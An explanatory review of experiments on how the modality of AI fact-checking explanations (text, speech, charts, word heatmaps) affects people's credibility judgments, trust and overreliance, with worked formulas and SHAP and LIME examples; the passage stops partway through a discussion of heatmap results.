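# How the Form of AI Explanations Affects People's Judgment of Misinformation

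## What these tools show, and how their effect is measured

AI fact-checking tools assess a claim, news post, image or video and return a verdict, such as "false" or "manipulated". Many also give an explanation, which is anything the tool presents to account for its verdict, such as a paragraph of reasons, shaded words, a bar chart, a spoken message, a short label or a link to a document. The form of an explanation is called its modality.

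Developers add explanations so that people will accept the AI's correct verdicts and catch its wrong ones. These aims can conflict, because a fluent paragraph supporting a wrong verdict makes the error harder to catch. Developers also face pressure from regulation. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Transparency* that the European Union's AI Act imposes transparency duties without settling what counts as a meaningful explanation. Researchers use controlled experiments to test whether an explanation adds anything to a bare verdict, and whether it helps people notice the AI's errors or only makes them agree more often. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of a tool and compare what the groups go on to believe or do.

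### One claim, from verdict to judgment

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, built an interface with all the usual parts. A participant reads a claim from a professional fact-checking site, for instance that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever returning the energy used to build it. The AI's verdict, "False", and a certainty score of 31% appear next to the claim. The researchers computed the score from how evenly the language model split its probability between "true" and "false", so a low score means the model was close to undecided. An explanation in numbered paragraphs traces the claim to a meme that cut a quotation short. According to the full quotation, a badly placed windmill may never return that energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Two boxes, closed until the participant clicks on them, contain the evidence,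 meaning the documents on which the verdict is based. The explanation is only the tool's account of those documents.

Experiments differ in the decision they ask users to make at the end. Many ask users to rate the post or label it "true" or "false". Warren and colleagues began that way, but in pilot sessions people read the evidence and ignored the AI. So they changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research", and gave people five minutes per claim. The new wording limits what one can calculate from the results.

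An explanation can vary in its form, its content and when it appears, and experiments often change more than one of these at once. Schmitt and colleagues gave one group of users a news article with highlighted passages and a readability score, and another group a written rationale based on material from the fact-checking site Snopes. If the second group does better, the cause could be the prose form, but it could just as easily be the facts from outside the article, which highlights cannot add. Changing the form while holding the content fixed takes deliberate design, as in a six-group experiment that gave users the same information as text, speech and charts. Warren and colleagues instead kept the form constant, using numbered paragraphs of matched length, and varied the content, so that one group read why the AI had reached its verdict and another read why it was more or less certain of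 it.

Timing is easier to overlook than form. In cognitive forcing, the user must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output. The output can be worded exactly as in an ordinary interface, but the user compares it with a judgment already made. *The Landscape of User-Centered Misinformation Interventions* (Hartwig, Doell and Reuter, 2024) reviews 163 papers and sorts the interventions by nine kinds of design, by whether the user's role is active or passive, and by five points at which an intervention can arrive. Separating form from timing in this way also helps when reading a single experiment, because a warning before a post and a correction after it may differ in both.

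### From shaded words to written reasons

In 2018 the typical research tool was a classifier, a program trained on thousands of labelled examples to sort new ones into true and false. Popat's doctoral thesis (2019) describes one called CredEye, which assessed a claim the user typed in and let them browse snippets of the articles behind the assessment. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Web Credibility Analysis* page, the method considered whether each article supported or refuted the claim, the style of its language and the reliability of its source.

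A second system from the same group, DeClarE, let a neural network learn such signals for itself. Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018), in *DeClarE*, sent each political claim to a search engine, took the top 30 results and cut from each article the 100 words that best matched the claim. The network then compared every word in the snippet with the claim and gave it a raw score a′. It turned the scores into weights that add up to one:

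αₖ = exp(a′ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a′ⱼ)

Here αₖ is the weight of the k-th word. The network used the weights to condense the article, combined the result with what it had learned about the speaker and the publisher, and produced a credibility score. The average over all articles decided the verdict. (Popat and colleagues speak of credibility because they regard fully objective truth as often elusive.)

DeClarE then used the same weights to explain its verdict, shading words with higher weights more darkly. For a claim by the US senator Barbara Boxer that her opponent's plan would mean slashing Social Security and Medicare, it returned "false", and the words it highlighted in a New York Times article included "barely true" and "sketchy evidence". This shading was an early technique related to what researchers now call feature attribution, which scores how much each word or other input affected the model's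 output. Users can see which words mattered but have to work out why. The verdicts were also often wrong. On claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, DeClarE correctly classified about 67% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones.

Tools for ordinary web users lagged behind even this. Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), in *Verify as You Go*, compared eleven earlier browser extensions and found that most gave no explanation at all. One exception, COVID-FakeExplainer, used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its input words, and Sallami and Aïmeur argue that such technical displays put off people without training. Their own extension, Aletheia, works quite differently:

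1. A language model extracts the main claim and turns it into a search query.
2. The tool retrieves ten web results and drops any from a blacklist of 1,044 unreliable sites.
3. The language model labels each remaining source as supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated to it.
4. A further call to the model combines the labels into "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a written explanation.
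5. If the score falls below 50, or the information is insufficient, the tool rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in all.

The user ends up with a written explanation that argues for the verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the same shift across language research generally, from highlights to free text and then to reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Sun distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, useful if it helps them reach their goal, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and readers usually can't tell whether it is faithful. Experiments on users mostly measure plausibility and usefulness.

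By 2026 much of this had moved onto the platforms. Users of X reply to a post, tag the platform's assistant Grok and ask whether the post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no support. The bare verdict that researchers use as a control condition therefore also occurs in practice. Language models now also write for Community Notes, the system through which X users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a three-month trial in which a language model wrote 1,614 notes. Raters of differing political views rated them more positively than human notes on the same posts. These ratings don't show what readers came to believe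 about the posts.

### Judgments, trust and reliance

The most direct measure of an explanation's effect is the credibility judgment, a user's rating of how believable or accurate an item is. These ratings can mislead on their own, because a tool can lower belief in false posts without improving discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of true and false items. Suppose people rate true posts at 4.5 out of 7 and false posts at 3.5. A tool that makes everyone more suspicious might lower these averages to 3.5 and 2.5. Belief in false posts has dropped by a full point, but discernment is still one point. A larger gap means people are better at telling true posts from false ones, and a study that shows them only false posts cannot measure it.

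Misplaced doubt is also fairly common. Wack and Warren distinguish believing a false post from doubting a true one, and cite earlier experiments in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. In their data, Grok rated 51.4% of the questioned posts that received a clear verdict as true. Grok is fallible, so the exact share is uncertain. If the figure is roughly right, about half the people who ask are doubting something they should believe, and a tool that only teaches suspicion would harm them.

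Trust is the user's reported confidence in the tool, usually measured by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows the tool's verdict. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. They also note that people often form trust by applying a rule of thumb to cues such as a professional look or the presence of many links, without weighing the content of the explanation. By this account, an explanation can raise trust just by being there. Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is.

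Trust and behaviour are separate, so a study can find an effect on one and none on the other. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues (2025) had 99 participants judge posts on a simulated social network with two versions of a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, by then an old model. The versions differed only in their opening message. One gave the likelihood that the post contained misinformation, while the other said that opinions on the post varied and offered help. Participants judged 82% of posts correctly with the first version and 76% with the second. Their trust scores were 4.10 and 4.01 on a six-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have concluded that the two designs were equally good if they had used only the questionnaire.

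Overreliance is following a tool when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only a verdict and a score used the AI's prediction 72.8% of the time when it was correct and 35.5% of the time when it was incorrect. The 35.5% is a rate of overreliance. The 27.2% of the time that participants didn't use a correct prediction is at most a loose measure of underreliance, because those who chose to do more research had not necessarily decided that the AI was wrong.

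Following a verdict also doesn't prove that someone was influenced by it, because some people would have reached the same answer unaided. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested 80 crowdworkers with explanations from GPT-3.5, a model that is now outdated. When the explanation supported the wrong answer, users gave that answer 65% of the time, but people without help got the same claims wrong 51% of the time. The explanation can therefore account for about 14 of the 65 percentage points.

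### No AI, a bare verdict, a verdict with reasons

To measure the effect of an explanation, a researcher can compare three groups: people who see no AI output, people who see only a verdict, and people who see the verdict with its explanation. The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of the verdict, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of adding the explanation. Many studies compare only the first and third groups, which measures the combined effect but doesn't separate the two contributions. Any claim about explanations themselves therefore needs at least a verdict-only control.

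*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups. The control group saw unlabelled posts, the second saw warning labels on false content, and the third saw the same labels with an explanation of how the system had generated them. The outcome was whether people intended to share the posts. This design can tell us only a limited amount about other tools, because the explanation described the labelling process in general and gave no reasons why a particular post was false, and because intending to share a post is different from believing it.

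Si and colleagues compared giving people no help with giving them an explanation, but had no group that saw only the verdict. Accuracy rose from 59% without help to 74% with the explanation. The explanation contained the verdict, which was right on 78% of the claims, so a participant who followed the verdict alone would have scored 78% on average, better than the people who read the explanations did. The study therefore can't rule out that the whole 15-point gain came from the verdict.

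Schmitt and colleagues, by contrast, did not include a group without AI. Of their 406 participants, 133 saw a news article, its source details and the AI's truthfulness rating. A second group also saw highlights, and a third saw written reasons instead of highlights. This design cleanly tests what the explanations add, but it does not show whether the AI as a whole helps. That limitation is reasonable if the tool is going to exist anyway.

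Even with a proper control, the measured effect of an explanation depends on what else the tool offers. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment could open the evidence, and 83% of the verdict-only control group opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups given written explanations. The control group partly made up for the missing reasons by reading the sources. The experiment therefore measures what an explanation adds when people can already open the evidence, and the effect might be quite different in a tool without evidence boxes.

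### Why the AI's own accuracy decides the result

For claims that are either true or false, a single formula ties these measures together. Let a be the AI's accuracy, R the share of its correct verdicts that users follow, and W the share of its wrong verdicts that users follow. Then

user accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

The first term counts the cases where the user accepts a correct AI judgment, and the second counts the cases where the user rejects an incorrect one. Overreliance is W, and underreliance is 1 − R.

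In a hypothetical example, users of a tool that gives only a verdict follow 80% of its correct verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones. If the tool adds a persuasive explanation, they follow more of both, 90% of the correct verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. If it instead adds an informative explanation, which gives them something to check, they follow 85% of the correct verdicts but only 30% of the wrong ones.

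| What users see | R | W | User accuracy at a = 0.6 | at a = 0.8 | at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Verdict with persuasive explanation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Verdict with informative explanation | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

When the AI is right 80% of the time, users' accuracy with the persuasive explanation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 they reach with the bare verdict. A researcher who tested only this case would report that the explanation helps. When the AI is right 60% of the time, the same explanation lowers the same users' accuracy from 0.68 to 0.62. An explanation that raises R by ΔR and W by ΔW improves users' accuracy only if a × ΔR is larger than (1 − a) × ΔW. With rises of 0.10 and 0.30, a must be above 0.75. The informative explanation raises R and lowers W, so it improves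 on the bare verdict however often the AI is right.

As the last column of the table shows, if the AI in a study is never wrong, W has no effect on the result and the persuasive explanation looks like the best of the three. (It overtakes the informative one once a passes about 0.91.) Researchers set a when they choose the items. Warren and colleagues made the AI wrong on half of their eight claims, which exposes overreliance well but makes it wrong more often than most people would tolerate in a real product. An average accuracy figure from one experiment therefore does not carry over to a tool with a different error rate, though separate figures for R and W carry over somewhat better.

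Each version can also be compared with a user who always copies the AI and so scores exactly a. At a = 0.8, only people given the informative explanation score higher than that. The other two groups would have done better by copying the AI, which is an uncomfortable result for a tool meant to support human judgment.

With Si and colleagues' values of R = 0.87, W = 0.65 and a = 0.78, the formula predicts 76% accuracy, close to the 74% they measured. The small difference probably arises because each participant saw only 20 of the 200 claims, so some met more wrong explanations than others. Without help, people were right on 61% of the claims that the model got right and 49% of those it got wrong. On these numbers, explanations beat no help whenever the model is right more than about 35% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Beating no help is therefore weak evidence that the reasons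 in the explanations had any effect.

The data from Warren and colleagues do not fit the formula directly, because "do more research" is not an answer to whether a claim is true, but their rates are still informative. People used 76.1% of correct predictions and 39.5% of incorrect ones with a verdict-focused explanation, compared with 72.8% and 35.5% with the bare verdict. Both rates were a few points higher with the explanation, as in the persuasive case, but the differences between groups were small enough to be chance.

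The accuracy of the tools people use now is in dispute. Renault and colleagues (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of posts from 2025, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. In August 2026, Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda. The same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several chatbots.

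The formula makes two simplifications that matter for reading real results. It assumes a verdict of "true" or "false", but in Wack and Warren's data, 20.0% of the posts that Grok answered got a mixed verdict and another 2.1% got none. It is not obvious what following a mixed verdict would mean. The formula also treats R and W as fixed, but people who catch the AI in obvious mistakes may later follow fewer of its verdicts, including the correct ones.

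## Text, audio and charts carrying the same information

In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) separated form from content by presenting the same explanation in five ways. Their experiment is probably the most direct test of how modality affects people's judgment of misinformation. It seems to have no published replication, so the details of the experiment matter a lot.

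### One template, five forms

The researchers took 40 statements from the training data of CredEye and DeClarE, the two systems from Popat's group. The statements originally came from Snopes and PolitiFact, and ten fell into each of four categories: not credible, somewhat not credible, somewhat credible and credible. Each of the 375 participants rated one statement from each category on a slider from 1 (not credible) to 100 (credible). A rating counted as correct if it fell in the statement's quarter of the scale, so a "credible" statement needed at least 76. Random ratings would be correct about 25% of the time.

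The explanation began with the system's label, such as "somewhat credible". It then gave the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles behind that figure, how many of them supported or opposed the claim, and the average credibility of the sources. One group read this as text, and another heard a speech synthesiser read the same sentences. A third group saw the numbers as two bar charts and a pie chart. Two more groups got the charts with either the text or the speech. A control group of 80 people rated the statements without any AI.

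The content differed slightly across the groups. The charts showed every number in the template but apparently not the label, so people who saw only charts had to infer that the system had rated a claim credible from, for example, a bar at 85%.

The table gives the share of ratings in the correct bin. The mean ratings come from Robbemond's *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted decision-making* (2023), a master's thesis on the same experiment. The last column is the difference between the two means, a simple measure of discernment.

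| What participants got | Ratings in the right bin | Mean rating of "credible" statements | Mean rating of "not credible" statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34.1% | 44.6 | 31.8 | 13 |
| Charts | 38.6% | 55.2 | 21.4 | 34 |
| Text | 47.2% | 64.9 | 17.2 | 48 |
| Charts with text | 49.6% | 64.1 | 17.4 | 47 |
| Charts with speech | 55.3% | 65.7 | 20.9 | 45 |
| Speech | 55.6% | 66.7 | 19.3 | 47 |

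Charts alone did not significantly change the share of correct ratings compared with no AI (p = 0.32), while the other four versions increased it. Adding charts to text or speech did not significantly improve on text or speech alone.

The right-bin score is harsh, though, because it counts a rating of 75 for a "credible" statement as just as wrong as a rating of 1. Half of the speech group rated these statements at 75 or lower. Measured by the gap, text and speech do equally well, and charts alone do much better than no AI. The people who saw charts seem to have moved in the right direction, but not as far as the text and speech groups.

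Most of the benefit came from the true statements. Without AI, people on average rated "credible" statements below the middle of the scale, which is the kind of misplaced doubt that Wack and Warren worry about. When the researchers tested each bin separately, they found significant gains over the control only for "credible" and "somewhat credible" statements. For "somewhat not credible" statements, the AI groups' average ratings were between 24.6 and 28.6, near the bottom of the correct range of 26 to 50. A mild warning apparently led many people to treat a claim as simply false.

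### What the accuracy figures measure

The AI in this experiment was never wrong, because the researchers gave each statement a label and numbers that fitted its true bin. The real DeClarE was often wrong. With a perfect AI, the accuracy formula from the previous section reduces to R, the share of correct verdicts that users follow. The 55.6% for speech is therefore the rate at which participants agreed with the AI, and a participant who copied every verdict would have scored 100%. Even the best group departed from a correct verdict in over 40% of its ratings, which is a fair amount of underreliance.

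The experiment can't measure overreliance. The explanation also couldn't have revealed an error, because the researchers chose its percentages and article counts to match the verdict.

The control group didn't see a verdict, so a verdict alone, such as "somewhat credible", might have worked as well as the full explanation. Robbemond and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and suggest a follow-up with a verdict-only group.

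Participants also agreed with the system more as they went along. Only 35.5% of first ratings were correct, compared with 63.2% of fourth ratings. They got no feedback, so they could not have learned from their mistakes. They may have become used to the slider, but they probably also became more willing to follow the system. The rise was steepest among those whose first rating was furthest from the system's. Some of that is expected, because people who give an unusually extreme first answer tend to give a less extreme one next time. If the AI had been wrong on the fourth statement, the same growing agreement would have made participants' ratings less accurate.

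The statistics need some care too. Each person gave four ratings, and the researchers tested the accuracy figures as if every rating came from a different person. The published numbers are enough to check this. The 62 people in the text group made 248 ratings, 117 of them correct, and the control group made 320, with 109 correct. A chi-square test on those counts gives 9.49, exactly the published value. But one person's ratings probably resemble each other, since someone who trusts the system will tend to follow it repeatedly. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the statistic should shrink by a factor of

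1 + (4 − 1) × ρ

The value of ρ is unknown. If it is 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the result for text against the control falls to 5.0, which no longer meets the study's threshold of p < 0.0033. The result for speech against the control falls from 24.57 to 12.9 and still meets it. This problem mostly doesn't affect the tests on "credible" statements, because each person rated about one of them. In those tests, text, speech and both combinations all beat the control. So the AI did help, but the size of the advantage for text is less certain than the published p-value of 0.002 suggests.

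The evidence for ranking the forms is weaker still. Even when every rating is counted as independent, the same test gives p ≈ 0.08 for speech against text and p ≈ 0.07 for text against charts. Only the advantage of speech over charts is clear (p < 0.001).

Trust scores from a 19-item questionnaire differed little between groups, and the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The control group had the second-highest average, 57.4, although it had never seen the system it was rating. Its answers probably reflect attitudes to automation in general, so they are a poor baseline. In their discussion, Robbemond and colleagues first write that speech raised trust and engagement, and then that neither difference was significant. Their tests support only the second statement.

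The sample was also narrow. Of the 375 participants, 78% were women and 62% were between 18 and 27, so the results may not apply to older people, who might respond differently to a synthetic voice or a pie chart.

### Cognitive load theory and the modality effect

Robbemond and colleagues based their design on cognitive load theory, an account of learning based on the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information while they think. According to the theory, working memory has two partly separate channels, for what people hear and what they see. A diagram and a written caption compete for the visual channel. Speaking the caption instead spreads the load over both channels and leaves the learner more capacity for understanding. Psychologists call this advantage the modality effect. In the first test, in 1995, students learned geometry better from a diagram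 with spoken text than from one with written text.

The theory implies that charts with speech should beat charts with text in the experiment. Accuracy was higher with speech (55.3% against 49.6%), but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.25), and the gap between true and false statements very slightly favors charts with text. The theory has no clear implication for speech alone against text alone, because neither version includes a picture that competes with the words, yet speech and text differed more in that comparison.

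A related finding, the redundancy effect, fits somewhat better. When two sources carry the same information and each makes sense alone, people gain nothing from having both, and may even do worse because they spend effort working out that the two match. The charts and sentences in the experiment repeated each other by design, and adding the charts made almost no difference. But the result would be the same if participants were indifferent to the charts, so it only weakly supports the theory.

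The modality effect is also less well established than its place in textbooks suggests. ACU's *Modality and multimedia*, a summary for teachers from Australian Catholic University, cites a 2005 meta-analysis in which narrated pictures improved learning, but less so when students set their own pace or the text was short and simple. Participants in the credibility experiment read four short sentences at their own speed, so the effect should have been small. The same summary reports a 2012 reanalysis that found publication bias had inflated earlier estimates. *Where did the modality principle in multimedia learning go?* (2011) reports two failed attempts to replicate the effect, one with 60 people who studied an animation of how lightning forms. Wang, Xie and Li (2016) ran a meta-analysis of 91 studies after other researchers had found that written words worked better than spoken ones.

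A more basic mismatch is that cognitive load theory concerns how well people learn material, whereas the experiment measured whether they accepted a machine's verdict. Someone can understand an explanation perfectly and still reject the verdict.

### Charts that people like and text that works better

People's preferences are a poor guide to which form of explanation helps them. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, textual or hybrid*, asked people to estimate how long a news article would take to read. According to Robbemond and colleagues, participants preferred graphical explanations but performed better with textual ones. Robbemond and colleagues also describe two small studies by Tsai and Brusilovsky on recommender systems, which suggest people or products. The 15 participants in the first study preferred visual explanations to text.

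A display that people like can also mislead them. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 33 people, also described in Robbemond's thesis, every visual explanation raised trust in a classifier, but the visuals could also persuade users to accept its wrong answers. The credibility experiment could not have detected whether its charts caused this kind of harm.

People don't always prefer pictures, either. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people received explanations of an AI agent's behaviour in three forms: sentences, maps of which inputs mattered, and decision trees, which lay out a choice as a branching series of questions. Participants liked the sentences best and did better with them than with the maps. They liked the decision trees least and took longest over them, but made the fewest mistakes in a row with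 them. The researchers suggest that a tree makes it easier for people to see why the last decision was wrong and correct their understanding of the agent. If that is right, a designer relying on a satisfaction survey would have discarded the form that best helped people recover from an error.

The task probably matters as much as the form. The charts in the misinformation experiment displayed three or four numbers that fit easily into two sentences, so a chart adds little there. A decision tree shows a structure that would be tedious to read as prose. Neither result can show whether charts in general are worse than text.

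### Spoken explanations

Researchers have tested very few spoken explanations. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a systematic review, counts 76 uses of visual explanations, 50 of text and three of audio. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, found one with a voice interface, which ran on smart glasses. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) treats an explanation as a signal sent from model to user and compares voice and text by simulation. The simulation had no human participants, so its results depend on its assumptions.

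*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) is the most relevant recent experiment with people, although it did not study misinformation. Participants played a fast-paced game alongside an AI agent that explained itself in either text or speech. Average scores were 116.0 with speech and 112.9 with text, and mental demand was practically the same. With about 24 people in the comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference. The participants' comments are more informative than the scores because they show that several people in the text group did not notice the explanations until later sessions, while everyone in the speech group heard them.

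Attention might also explain the advantage of speech in the credibility experiment. Robbemond found that the two groups with audio took significantly longer, and attributes the extra time to the length of the recordings. Readers can skim a template they have seen before, but a recording plays at a set speed. If attention is the reason, a layout that made people stop and read might give text the same advantage.

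The best evidence that holding people's attention is different from helping them judge information comes from research on smart speakers. *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in Germany, with 399 and 398 participants. One group read six answers to everyday questions, such as how many bones the human body has or what to do on meeting a wolf, presented as search results. The other group heard an Alexa voice read the same text. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7.

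People found the spoken version more credible in both experiments, by about 0.2 points. The effect on false answers is more worrying:

| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| Experiment 1, heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 2, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

Hearing answers instead of reading them barely changed people's ratings of accurate answers but raised their ratings of inaccurate ones, so discernment fell by half in the first experiment and by about a third in the second. Even readers showed weak discernment, rating false answers above 5 out of 7 on average. In the first experiment, leaving out the source lowered credibility for readers but not for listeners. This difference between readers and listeners did not replicate in the second experiment, although listeners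 again rated unsourced answers as highly as those with a reputable source.

These answers did not explain a verdict, and participants believed they were testing either a search engine or a smart speaker, so their ideas about the device may account for part of the effect. If the pattern carries over to fact-checking tools, spoken explanations would increase overreliance. The experiment with five forms could not have detected this because it included no wrong verdicts.

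Utz, in *Hearing or Reading*, gives two reasons. A human-like voice makes the exchange feel like a conversation, and people normally assume that the other party in a conversation is telling the truth. Speech is also harder to check because a listener can't glance back at an earlier sentence. Utz gives the example of an answer that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have them. People noticed contradictions like this less often when they heard them than when they read them. The effect may extend beyond voice assistants. According to a University of Chicago laboratory's description of three experiments by Geipel and colleagues (2023), people thought the benefits of a fairly new technology outweighed its risks by a wider margin when they heard about it than when they read about it.

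Gaiser later completed a doctoral thesis on the subject at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen. According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), Gaiser sees promise in interactive functions for verifying an answer, but only if people use them instead of accepting the first thing they hear.

*When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), on fact-checking podcasts and other audio, addresses the difficulty of going back over audio. It recommends that every explanation pair a transcript passage with a playable clip of three to ten seconds and the speaker's name. Users could reread the words and hear the sarcasm or hesitation that a transcript loses. This would give them something to check, which a spoken summary of article counts does not, but the proposal still needs to be tested in an experiment where some of the verdicts are wrong.

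## Highlighted words and importance charts

The charts in Robbemond and colleagues' experiment showed how many web articles supported or opposed a claim. Feature attribution displays instead show scores for the words of the post itself, either by shading some of the words or by charting one bar per word. Similar methods shade regions of photographs. Misinformation researchers mostly compute the scores with attention, LIME or SHAP, which measure different things but produce similar-looking displays.

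### How a word gets its score

Attention takes the least extra computation of these methods because the model has already calculated the weights. DeClarE, for example, shades words by the weights it used to condense the text. Those weights add up to one, so a word's darkness shows only its weight relative to the other words, and even a bland text gets some shading. The weights also have no direction, so a dark word may have pushed the verdict toward "true" or "false". The network continues computing after it applies the weights, so deleting the darkest word sometimes barely changes the verdict.

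LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, treats the detector as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. To explain the verdict on one post, the program does the following:

1. It makes many copies of the post and deletes a random set of words from each.
2. It runs the detector on every copy and records the "fake" score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that have lost few words, because they are closest to the original.
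4. It fits a simple model that predicts the score from the words that each copy still contains.

The simple model is usually a weighted sum:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy kept word i and 0 if it didn't, and bᵢ is the word's LIME score. A positive bᵢ means the word pushes the prediction toward "fake".

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the words, and the winnings are the change in the detector's score. The method adds the words one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages each word's effect over every possible order.

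Suppose a detector gives a post a "fake" score of 0.50 with neither "shocking" nor "cure" in it, 0.70 with only "shocking", 0.60 with only "cure", and 0.90 with both.

| Order of arrival | "shocking" adds | "cure" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "shocking" first | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| "cure" first | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two SHAP scores add up to 0.40, the distance from 0.50 to 0.90. Because the words reinforce each other, they add 0.40 together but only 0.20 and 0.10 alone, and SHAP splits the extra 0.10 evenly between them. A SHAP score is therefore an average, and can differ from the effect of deleting the word. Deleting "shocking" from the full post would lower the post's score by 0.30, more than the word's SHAP score of 0.25.

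For a post of n words, the SHAP score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and f(S) is the detector's score for a post that contains only the words in S. A 15-word headline has 32,768 subsets, so software normally estimates the scores from a sample of them.

LIME can give slightly different numbers for the same post, depending on how much weight the developer gives each version of it. If a copy with one word missing counts half as much as the full post, and a copy with both missing counts a quarter as much, the best-fitting sum gives "shocking" 0.27 and "cure" 0.17. If all four versions count equally, it gives 0.25 and 0.15. The chart doesn't show which weighting the developer chose.

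With any of these methods, a highlight means that the word influenced the model's output, not that the word is false. A detector might highlight "shocking" because the word was more common in the false posts it was trained on, but a true post can also contain it. A false post may depend on an invented death toll that gets no shading because the detector's training didn't include the real number. People use highlighter pens to mark the important part of a page, so it's easy to misread the shading as marking what's important or wrong in the claim.

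### Whether word heatmaps prevented overtrust

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, gave people a queue of news stories, half of them true, and asked them to share 12 they believed were true. Participants could also report a story as fake or skip it. The researchers recruited 220 people and kept 201 after dropping those who rushed or barely used the interface. They ordered the stories so that, for every participant, the AI assistant made one mistake after every three correct verdicts, an accuracy of 75%.

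One group had no assistant, and another saw the assistant's verdict with a confidence figure. Three more groups also got explanations. One saw heatmaps of attention weights over the headline and related articles. Another saw charts of how much each article and its source had counted, along with the three most important sentences. The last group saw both kinds of explanation. The researchers removed very small scores from the heatmaps, which made them clearer but slightly less faithful to the model.

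When people had all the explanations, 75.05% of the stories they shared were true, compared with 68.4% when they had no AI (p = 0.050). The explanations gave no significant gain over the verdict alone. Sharing only the stories that the assistant called true would also have scored about 75%, so people with the full set of explanations did about as well as if they had followed its verdicts.

The explanations didn't help people predict the assistant's verdicts significantly better than seeing the verdict alone, either. Near the end of the task, a pop-up question asked participants to guess the assistant's next verdict. The heatmap group guessed correctly 54.65% of the time and the group shown every explanation 62.20%, where chance was 50%. More of the heatmap group did learn what kind of information the assistant used, with 63.5% writing afterwards that keywords mattered to it, compared with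 17.9% of those who saw only the verdict.

The effect on trust was larger:

| What participants saw | Their estimate of the assistant's accuracy (true figure 75%) | Agreement with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.05% | about 0.70 |
| Verdict with word heatmaps | 45.55% | 0.51 |
| Verdict with article and source charts | 58.70% | about 0.70 |
| Verdict with all explanations | 50.38% | about 0.70 |

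The heatmap group's agreement was significantly lower than every other group's. Its estimate of the assistant's accuracy was significantly lower than only one other group's, the group with article and source charts.

Mohseni and colleagues see this as a good result because they think participants noticed that the detector relied on keywords and so avoided trusting it too much. I don't think their study design supports this interpretation.

 

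The assistant was right 75% of the time in every group. All four groups guessed far lower, so by this measure none of them overtrusted it. The heatmap group was furthest off, underestimating the assistant's accuracy by almost 30 points.

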